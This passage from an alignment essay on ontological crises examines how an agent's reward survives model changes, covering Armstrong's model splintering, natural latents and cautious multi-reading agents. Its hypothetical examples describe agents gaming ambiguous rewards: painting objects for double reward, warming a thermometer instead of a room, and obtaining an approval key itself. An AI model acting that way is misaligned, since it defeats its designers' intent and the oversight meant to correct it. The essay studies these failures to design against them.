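| Rube painted blue | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
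| Blegg painted red | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

Each of the first two rows has the same value in every column, so no test on ordinary objects could tell these rewards apart. The last column has the wrong sign for red, but this does no harm while the agent only sorts ordinary objects. Even if it can see only an object's colour, it can infer that a red one is also a smooth, dark cube. But if the agent can make new objects, it would get twice the reward for a rube painted blue as for an ordinary one, so it would start painting. A simulation requirement can't prevent this, because it compares the two models, and all of these rewards are defined on the same pair of models.

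### Natural refactorings

Taken literally, the definition allows even stranger rewards. Suppose the new model contains one extra object, an ordinary rube. A reward that counts every red object except this one still agrees with R_red on all the old cases. We can always invent such an exception, so any revision that added an object would leave the goal ambiguous.

Armstrong therefore considers only "natural" refactorings. In *Model splintering formalism*, a change of model splinters a reward if the new model doesn't have exactly one natural refactoring of it. Adding features doesn't always cause splintering. If every object is still an ordinary rube or blegg, all the weighted sums agree and the agent can use any of them, but a single furred rube makes them disagree.

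The formalism requires natural refactorings to have "some naturalness or simplicity properties" but doesn't specify which. Armstrong admits this is vague. He suggests that simplicity might mean the length of the shortest program, and that naturalness may be a matter of degree. He also notes that which refactorings count as natural depends on the features the model starts with, for example whether it records temperature or the difference from a standard temperature. Similarly, if "red, but not the extra object" were one of the model's basic features, counting the objects with that feature would be simple, and counting all red objects would require an added clause.

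The order of the steps matters too. Suppose that in training every red object is a cube and every blue one is an egg, but elsewhere colour and shape vary independently. If the agent first moves out of training with a model that records only colour, and adds shape later, the natural reward at each step is the number of red objects. If it makes both changes at once, the number of cubes is an equally natural reward. Armstrong concludes that the agent should always compare its latest model with the original training model, so that it doesn't miss an ambiguity by changing models in small steps.

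The natural choice can also be wrong. One reader imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot ought to leave it alone, but a preference for simplicity would rule out such an arbitrary exception.

### Would richer labels fix the reference?

A defender of simulation requirements can answer that the labels in these examples were too poor. If the designer had labelled the stones "real diamond" and "fake diamond", a bisimulation could not have merged them. This is true, but someone has to decide which states of the new model get each label. Suppose the old utility depends only on labels, so that U_old(o) = u(L_old(o)) for some function u. Once the designer has fixed L_new for every new state, the new utility function is simply

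U_new(n) = u(L_new(n))

and no translation problem remains. Deciding whether a carbon-14 nucleus gets the label "carbon" is the same decision as whether it counts towards the goal. The simulation test still tells her something useful, namely whether the agent's policies will go on avoiding or reaching the states with a given label. It relies on the labels being right and can't check them.

She could try to avoid the decision by using a label that a sensor can read. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong describes a toy case in which images of smiling people have the word "happy" written on them and the other images have "sad". The text matches the expressions only because nothing can yet change one without the other. Once the AI system gains the ability to change the text, some unsmiling faces are marked "happy".

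Another option is to let the structure of the model determine what its terms mean. Armstrong describes his features as purely syntactic, so temperature and the frequency of light are both just sets of positive numbers. He hopes that the relations between features, such as the ideal gas law, will largely fix their meaning. But PV = nRT stays the same if we exchange P and V, so an agent can't use it alone to work out whether its goal is to keep the pressure or the volume low. Exchanging them does change the van der Waals equation, so a richer theory can remove some ambiguities. But no amount of structure would distinguish the two stones, because exchanging them leaves the whole model unchanged.

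### Causes instead of labels

Arbital discusses the more promising idea of identifying diamonds as the causes of a set of labelled pictures. If real diamonds produced all the pictures, a perfect fake shouldn't qualify just because it looks the same. The agent's hypotheses would have to be causal models that a program can search, because an arbitrary program that predicts the webcam has no part that can be reliably identified as the cause of a picture. Even a causal model might be a simulation of some other program, as with AIXI-atomic.

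The cause of a picture is also ambiguous. It could be the light, the camera or the stone, and the stone could count as a diamond, a piece of carbon-12 or something that sparkles. The designer would have to add examples that separate these, and she can only include distinctions she knows about. Arbital also describes a risk that it credits to Paul Christiano. If the agent can model distant superintelligences, they might run many simulations of agents like it, and so control what it takes to be the most likely cause of its pictures.

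A search for matching causal structure can also succeed too easily. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies a method for finding out which algorithm a neural network implements. Researchers look for a map between the network's internal activity and the steps of the algorithm, then change the activity and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be. They also found maps with 100 per cent accuracy for untrained language models with random weights.

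Allowing only linear maps avoids this result, but it also assumes that networks store information linearly, which may be false. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without some such assumption, no principled way exists to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. They also found that the maps could be simpler the longer a model had trained, so complexity carries some information. But a designer who looks for "diamond" inside a learned world model must still decide how complex a map to accept, and a perfect match isn't evidence that she has found the concept.

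*Natural Latents* shows when a hidden variable is guaranteed to carry over from one model to another. Suppose two models make the same predictions about two separate parts of the world, and each has hidden variables that fully explain how the parts are related. A variable in the first model is guaranteed to be a function of the second model's variables only if either part alone is enough to determine its value. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium qualifies, at least approximately, because any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it. Whether an object is genuine or an undetectable fake does not qualify, because no observation reveals it, and a model that omits the distinction predicts just as well.

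Concepts that pass a test of matching behaviour may still cause problems later. *Declustering reclustering and filling in thingspace* warns that definitions become less useful as an AI system grows more powerful, because it can create things unlike any that existed when people wrote the definitions. For example, if all the red objects are cubes and all the cubes are red, "red" and "cube" pick out the same objects until someone has the paint and a reason to make a cube another colour.

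### Is the problem an artefact of the example?

A commenter on the Arbital article argues that the diamond maximizer makes the problem look harder than it is. Nobody would build a capable agent by writing down a theory of physics and pointing to the diamonds in it. The agent would have to learn what "diamond" or "programmer" means from experience, and it could use the same method again after its model of physics changed. More likely, its beliefs about what the word refers to would change along with its other beliefs.

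This seems right about AIXI-atomic, whose worst mistake comes from a rigid format that no sensible designer would choose. An agent that had learned about diamonds from examples would probably still recognise them after discovering nuclei. The point is less convincing for carbon-14 or the painted rubes, because the original examples fit every answer equally well, so learning from them again wouldn't help. For such cases, Arbital suggests that the agent ask its programmers rather than average over the possible readings. It warns that the agent might by then have lost track of what a programmer is, because it was told that programmers consist of carbon atoms and now finds only quantum fields. The commenter's point is a fair answer to that worry, since an agent that can still recognise diamonds should be able to recognise people. But the agent can ask about an ambiguity only if it notices one,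 and a simulation test between its models won't reveal that a painted rube is worth twice as much as a plain one.

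## Requirements weaker than simulation

A designer can limit how a goal moves between two models without requiring either to simulate the other. She can require a match only in familiar circumstances, attach the goal to something both models share, or have the agent keep several versions of the goal at once.

### Matching only within the tested range

Before relativity, engineers had tested Newtonian mechanics only on slow bodies, so a designer could require the two theories to agree for slow bodies only. Let D be the set of new states within the tested range, including the starting state. The old model O simulates the new model N within D if their states can be paired so that paired states have the same label and O can match every move of N that starts and ends in D.

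The proof that every new run is an old run still works until the agent leaves D. If a policy was guaranteed in O to avoid an outcome, that outcome can't occur in N while the agent is inside D, and the guarantee carries over in full if the policy never leaves D. To find such policies, one can delete from D every state where every action might lead outside, then repeat this on the remaining set until no more states can be deleted. If the starting state remains, an agent that always knows its state can stay inside forever.

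Staying within the range where the two models agree may defeat the agent's goal. For the ship that speeds up in steps of 100 metres per second, the Newtonian and relativistic models predict the same speedometer readings up to 500 kilometres per second. At that speed, the ship would take about 2,400 years to reach the beacon four light years away. An agent that wants to arrive within a few years has to go faster, and the guarantee doesn't cover those speeds.

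The agent may also leave the tested range without noticing. Suppose engineers tested the vessel only at sea level, and neither the labels nor the old model record air pressure. If the agent carries the vessel up a mountain, nothing in its history shows that it has left the range. An agent can also leave the range without changing its model. One reader of Armstrong's work imagines an image classifier that is trained on black cats and white dogs and learns to tell them apart by colour. It will call a white cat a dog, although its features and probabilities have not changed. A test that runs only when the agent changes its model would miss this mistake.

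Post's correspondence principle gives some reason to expect a good new model to meet this requirement, because the old model is best confirmed in the tested range. But tests have limited precision. If heating burst a vessel once in a hundred times, 300 heatings would produce no bursts about 5 per cent of the time. A new model that allows rare bursts may therefore fit all the tests and still fail the requirement. An upper limit of 1/100 on the probability of bursting would be closer to what the tests established.

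### A goal on a shared coarser model

De Blanc's agent expected a corridor of four squares and found five. A model C could have only three states: left end, middle and right end, each showing the sensor reading for that place. Moving right from the left end leads to the middle. Moving right from the middle leads either back to the middle or to the right end, and moving right from the right end changes nothing. Moves to the left are the mirror image.

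Pair each end of a corridor with the same end of C, and every interior square with the middle. C can then match every move to the right in both corridors:

| Move right in C | Matches in four squares | Matches in five squares |
|---|---|---|
| Left end to middle | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Middle to middle | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3, 3 to 4 |
| Middle to right end | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
| Right end to right end | 4 to 4 | 5 to 5 |

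The same works for moves to the left, so C simulates both corridors. It also simulates every other corridor of three or more squares.

The designer can define the goal on C by giving the right end a utility of 1 and the other two states a utility of 0. Each square takes the utility of its paired state, so square 4 has utility 1 in the old corridor and square 5 has utility 1 in the new one. The agent needs no translation map, even if it later finds a sixth square.

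But we can't prove from C that the agent ever arrives. Suppose a run is worth 1 if the agent ever reaches the right end and 0 otherwise. In the real corridors, an agent that starts at the left end and keeps moving right arrives after three or four moves. C also allows a run in which it stays in the middle for ever, so the worst case for this policy in C is 0. The worst case is also 0 for every other policy that starts at the left end, so an agent that ranks policies by their worst case in C has no reason to move right.

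The designer could add a fairness assumption of the kind Grumberg and Long use, to rule out runs in which the agent keeps moving right without ever reaching the end. The assumption holds in every finite corridor, and it restores the guarantee that the agent arrives, but it doesn't limit the number of moves. A battery that lasts three moves is enough in the old corridor but not in the new one. C can't show this difference because it matches corridors of any length.

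A more detailed shared model would support stronger guarantees, and one always exists. Joining the two corridors at a single starting state, so that the agent's first move takes it into one or the other, gives such a model. The joined model simulates both corridors, and an agent that keeps moving right in it arrives within four moves. In general, a policy guarantees an outcome in the joined model exactly when it guarantees that outcome in both of the originals. But the joined model contains each new square as a separate state, and the old utility function gives those squares no value. C could carry the goal across because it merged squares, but doing so also lost the deadline.

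The existence of a shared coarser model is therefore not enough to protect the agent's goals. Grumberg and Long's maximal environment would also simulate both corridors, but it guarantees nothing. The states that the coarse model merges must also be equally good. An agent whose job was to stand on old square 3 can't use C, because the middle also includes square 2.

The same reader of Armstrong's work recommends a version of this approach as good design practice. The designer writes the reward using only features that every later model will keep, and limits these to sensor readings and motor commands. The corridor goal qualifies because the sensor reports the right end. But de Blanc's objection to goals defined on percepts applies again when the goal is about the room rather than the thermometer.

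A coarse model that suits the goal can also help the designer detect deeper changes. If the corridor turned out to be a ring, so that moving right from the "right end" led to the "left end", C could not match that move. The designer would then know to reconsider what she meant by the right end.

### A joint model with the features of both

Merging states loses information, while Armstrong's *underlying model* keeps all of it. It starts from a morphism between two generalised models, which is a relation r that lets probability flow between their worlds without losing any. For finite models whose probabilities are fully defined, he proves that every morphism has an underlying model with the features of both models.

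Each world of the underlying model is a pair (w₀, w₁) of an old world and a new world that r links. A distribution Qᵣ gives each pair a probability. Summing Qᵣ over the new worlds gives the old probabilities Q₀, and summing it over the old worlds gives the new probabilities Q₁, so Qᵣ is a coupling of Q₀ and Q₁. Armstrong interprets the old and new models as consistent facets of one underlying reality.

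His proof builds Qᵣ by correcting a bad first guess:

1. Send all the probability of each old world to any one new world linked to it. Some new worlds will receive too much and others too little.
2. If the totals are wrong, the definition of a morphism ensures that a chain of links connects some world with too much to one with too little.
3. Shift a little probability along the chain, which reduces the total error.

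Some Qᵣ has the smallest possible error. That error must be zero, since otherwise one could reduce it further.

The appeal for goals is that every joint world contains an old world, so the old utility function still applies to it. An agent that knows only the new world can average over the old worlds that go with it:

U_new(w₁) = Σ U_old(w₀)·Qᵣ(w₀, w₁)/Q₁(w₁)

where the sum runs over w₀. This guarantees that the expected utility under Q₁ equals the old expected utility under Q₀.

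That guarantee is weak, because r usually doesn't determine Qᵣ. Suppose the old model describes a box as heavy or light, the new one describes it as copper or wooden, and each description has probability 1/2. The agent gets 1 for a heavy box and 0 for a light one. If r links heavy only to copper and light only to wooden, a copper box is worth 1. But if r links both weights to both materials, Qᵣ could make all the copper boxes heavy, make all the wooden boxes heavy, or make weight and material independent. A copper box is then worth 1, 0 or 1/2 respectively, although the average over all boxes is 1/2 in each case.

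The relation that links every old world to every new one is always a morphism when the probabilities in each model add up to 1. Any two such models therefore have an underlying model in which the old and new features are independent. In that model, every new world has the same value, so the goal can't guide the agent. The designer still has to solve the translation problem by deciding which worlds to link.

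The average can also mislead an agent that acts on it. If most copper boxes are heavy, the agent will value copper and may then start making hollow copper boxes. Qᵣ does not describe how the link between weight and material changes once the agent has a reason to break it.

### Imperfect morphisms

Armstrong doesn't think the picture of two consistent facets fits every change of theory, and he gives the move from Newton to Einstein as a counterexample. His imperfect morphisms are relations that only partly preserve the probabilities. One of the weakest kinds requires only that every old world with positive probability be linked to at least one new world with positive probability. A stricter version requires this in both directions.

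He measures the imperfection of r by the smallest change in the probabilities that would turn it into a true morphism:

L(r) = min [ Σ|Q₀ − Q₀′| + Σ|Q₁ − Q₁′| ]

The minimum is over all pairs of distributions Q₀′ and Q₁′ for which r is a morphism. L(r) is zero exactly when r is already a morphism. If two successive revisions both satisfy the two-way condition, the imperfection of the combined revision is at most the sum of their imperfections. This bound is useful for an agent that changes its model often, because two small errors can't combine into a large one.

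The chance of a burst is one in a million in one model of the vessel and one in a thousand in the other. If r links bursts to bursts, L(r) is about 0.002. If utilities lie within a range of width D and every possible old world has a counterpart, the expected utility of the translated goal differs from that of the old goal by at most D·L(r)/2. For utilities between −100 and 10, this bound is about 0.11.

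However, L measures how well a relation fits after someone has chosen it. In Armstrong's refraction example, the old model predicts a ray at about 45 degrees and the new one predicts 41. If r links equal angles, L(r) is 2, the largest possible value. If r links the old 45 to the new 41, L(r) is 0. The first relation keeps a goal of hitting a target at 45 degrees as it was, while the second changes the target to 41 degrees. A low L doesn't show that the designer would agree with that change.

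### Variables that every good model must contain

Some variables may survive a change of model without anyone having to choose the links. *Natural Latents*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, proves this for hidden variables that either of two observations reveals on its own, such as the temperature of a gas. Suppose Alice and Bob have models that agree on the joint probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂, though perhaps not on others. Alice's hidden variable is Λ_A and Bob's is Λ_B. Both satisfy mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the hidden variable. Then Λ_A is guaranteed to be a function of Λ_B, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if Λ_A also satisfies redundancy, which means that X₁ alone determines it and so does X₂ alone. A variable that meets both conditions is called a natural latent.

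Redundancy is sufficient because, once the value of Λ_B is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent but each still determines Λ_A. Two independent quantities can always agree only if they are constant, so Λ_A has a single value for each value of Λ_B. Redundancy is also necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, which trivially satisfies mediation, and Alice's variable would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ as well.

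The theorem still holds approximately if mediation and redundancy hold only approximately. In one example from *Natural Latents*, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The two results nearly always agree, and seeing one batch leaves an average of about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the other. The coin's bias therefore determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits.

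Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether their concepts will survive in theories nobody has yet proposed. The check requires the old theory to be right about two observations and the new theory to explain fully how they are related. It is more specific than the correspondence principle because it identifies which of the old theory's hidden variables must have a counterpart in the new one.

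This may settle little about a goal, as the example of phlogiston shows. Suppose a sample is either wholly burnt or wholly unburnt, and let X₁ and X₂ be the appearance of its two halves. Whether the sample contains phlogiston is then a natural latent in the old theory, since either half reveals it and it explains why the halves look alike. The theorem therefore guarantees that the oxygen theory has a hidden variable that determines it, which is whether the sample has combined with oxygen. But a designer who wanted phlogiston in the room still has to decide whether she wanted fuel or stale air.

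### Where natural latents run out

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Suppose a room is either warm or cold each day, and stays the same the next day with probability 0.8. Nothing except a constant can be worked out with certainty both from today's reading alone and from tomorrow's alone, and a constant doesn't explain why the readings are related. Natural latents are more common when one component of a system barely changes while everything else gets scrambled, because both early and late observations then reveal that component.

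The agreement condition is a more serious limit for an agent in an ontological crisis, because such an agent has usually changed its predictions. Approximate agreement isn't always enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰.

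The two agents' predictions diverge by only about 50 bits, but the natural latent is the whole million-bit message for the agent who trusts the channel and empty for the other. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. After seeing the first 50 bits come out correctly, the second agent could come to trust the channel, and its concept of what the two ends share would then grow from nothing to a million bits.

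One commenter doubts that this is a defect, because a short report of a decisive experiment should be able to change how scientists divide up the world. Another suggests that a realistic agent would keep separate concepts for the working channel and the broken one, instead of deriving one set from the mixture. Both replies seem reasonable as accounts of learning, but they are less reassuring for a designer who wants a goal to stay fixed, because under both, a little evidence can replace the concepts she used to write it.

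Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the idea from one hidden variable to many, organised by which observations each helps to explain. In the ideal case, each variable can be determined from any single observation that depends on it. Two models of this kind then have matching concepts: each variable in one is a function of the corresponding variable in the other and the variables above it. When the conditions hold only approximately, some information about a concept may end up in neighbouring concepts, and the match is guaranteed for a cluster of concepts instead of a single one.

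None of these theorems involves utility. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* connects them to values by arguing that people care about hidden variables in their own models of the world, not about the low-level state of the universe. If those variables are natural latents, a model that meets the theorem's conditions must contain enough information to recover them. Some of the variables people care about are not natural latents, such as whether a stone is a real diamond or a perfect fake. Even when they are, someone must work out which variables the goal depends on and how. In *The Plan*, John Wentworth (2025) leaves this until late in his research programme. He first wants to understand agency and abstraction well enough to interpret AI systems reliably, and then to search a system's internal concepts for a good target.

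### Acting cautiously under several readings

An agent could also accept that its goal now has several readings and keep them all. Armstrong proposes that the agent become more conservative the more a new model splinters its reward. He thinks other designs for cautious agents give little guidance about when to raise their caution setting, which his proposal would tie to splintering.

Suppose the readings are U₁, …, U_k. A cautious agent can choose the policy π whose lowest expected utility across the readings is highest:

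max over π of min over i of E[U_i | π]

In the rube and blegg factory, painting a rube blue doubles its value on Armstrong's odd sum but makes it worthless on the count of red objects. Ordinary rubes have the same value on every reading, so an agent that judges each option by its lowest value across the readings makes ordinary rubes and doesn't paint them.

The same method can catch some tampering that a simulation test would miss. Armstrong suggests that the agent's model include both a real feature, such as a room's temperature, and the reading of its detector, such as a thermometer. The two always agreed in training, so the reward could refer to either. Once the agent's model includes a cold room with a warm thermometer, the two interpretations of the reward conflict, and the agent has a reason to stop and ask before it warms the thermometer.

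If the list includes the designer's intended reading, the chosen policy does at least as well by her standard as its worst-case score. Robust Markov decision processes use the same argument, but with uncertain transitions instead of an uncertain goal. The guarantee fails if her reading is missing from the list, as the factory manager's exception for the rube in the display case would be.

The worst case also depends on where each utility function sets its zero. Suppose plan A scores 3 and 4 on two readings, and plan B scores 5 and 1. The cautious agent picks A. Adding 10 to every score on the second reading doesn't change how the plans rank on that reading, but the agent now picks B. A single reading can also stop the agent from acting. On the reading where "within three and a half years" means by the station's clock, no probe can reach the beacon in time, so every plan scores zero and the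 agent has no reason to launch.

The agent can avoid both problems by measuring how far each plan falls short of the best available plan under each reading, then picking the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. Every plan then has a shortfall of zero under the impossible reading, so the probe's clock determines the choice. But multiplying one reading's scores by ten can still change the choice, so the designer has to set a common scale.

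### Inverse reward design and typical worlds

Inverse reward design, a method from 2017, treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence about what she wants. Let w̃ be the reward she wrote, M̃ the environment she had in mind and w a candidate for her true reward. Then

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M̃)·P(w)

The method assumes that she was more likely to write w̃ if it produces behaviour in M̃ that scores well on w. Candidates for w that differ only in situations absent from M̃ therefore remain plausible. In the standard example, a robot's training maps contain grass and paths but no lava. The robot has no evidence of what lava is worth, so if it plans for the worst candidate, it avoids lava. It would also avoid something valuable that was missing from the maps.

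A follow-up, active inverse reward design, has the system choose questions for the designer that quickly narrow down the candidates. Armstrong regards his proposal as close to both, with a difference in emphasis. Both methods are used to infer an unknown reward, whereas he starts with a known reward on features that have become uncertain. The difference matters after an ontological crisis. In the simplest version of the lava example, lava was already a listed feature and only its weight was unknown. A nineteenth-century chemist's list would not have included neutrons, so someone would have to extend the candidates to the new features before the method could begin.

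Even then, the candidates may all ignore something that never varied in training. Armstrong's example is an AI system that learns to tell happy people from sad ones and then replaces people with humanoid robots. Everyone in the training data was human, so nothing in the reward penalised robots. He suggests adding a term that favours typical worlds, such as

R(e) + α·ln Q(e)

where Q(e) is the probability of environment e in the original model and α > 0 sets the strength. With α = 1, a world that had a probability of one in a million scores about 6.9 lower than one that had a probability of one in a thousand.

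Armstrong concedes that this is almost certainly too restrictive. If the model includes the date, every moment after training is atypical. People unlike those in the training data would also make a world less typical. He would let the designer exempt features such as time, but she must then know in advance which differences are harmless.

### What "ask the programmers" means in the new model

Caution works better if people can settle the ambiguity, but the number of possible questions grows quickly with the number of features. Four two-valued features that always went together in training allow 16 combinations, of which the agent has seen two. Ten such features allow 1,024, of which it has still seen only two. Armstrong therefore wants the agent to ask only about the ambiguities it encounters. The sorting robot never has to ask about a furred rube if people remove the odd objects first.

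People may not have an answer either. Armstrong imagines an AI system built in ancient Greece to increase people's honour. Honour has since split into reputation, personal integrity, chastity, vengeance and other things, and a Greek who was certain what the word meant would have had no ready way to choose among them. He distinguishes this from cases where people have a clear preference but haven't expressed it. Asking people helps in those cases, but the honour case requires them to make a new decision.

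The agent must also ask its question in terms that people understand. To ask a nineteenth-century designer whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, it would first have to teach her about neutrons, and its explanation could influence her answer. She might answer differently if the agent described carbon-14 as "carbon that decays" rather than "carbon with two extra neutrons".

A harder objection is that "programmer" may also stop having a single meaning, even for an agent that can still recognise people. The people who wrote the code may have left, and their successors may have different views. An agent that learns to predict its programmers' answers could treat its predictions as their answers. "Approval" could come to mean a considered judgement, a signature or the arrival of the right message.

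The designer could define approval as a message with a particular digital key, which the agent would recognise in any model because it is sensor input. But this would be a small goal defined on percepts, and the agent could satisfy it by obtaining the key itself. To guard against this, the agent could act only if approval holds under every interpretation of the word, so that the right people have understood the question, agreed and sent the message. The more interpretations there are, the fewer plans pass and the less the agent does.

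The agent then needs something safe to do while it waits. An instruction to stop its motors survives the change of model better than most instructions, because the old and new models have the same actions, but stopping may have different consequences in the new model. For example, switching off a pump is harmless in the old model if the pump only circulates warm water, but in the new model the pump may also keep a reactor cool.
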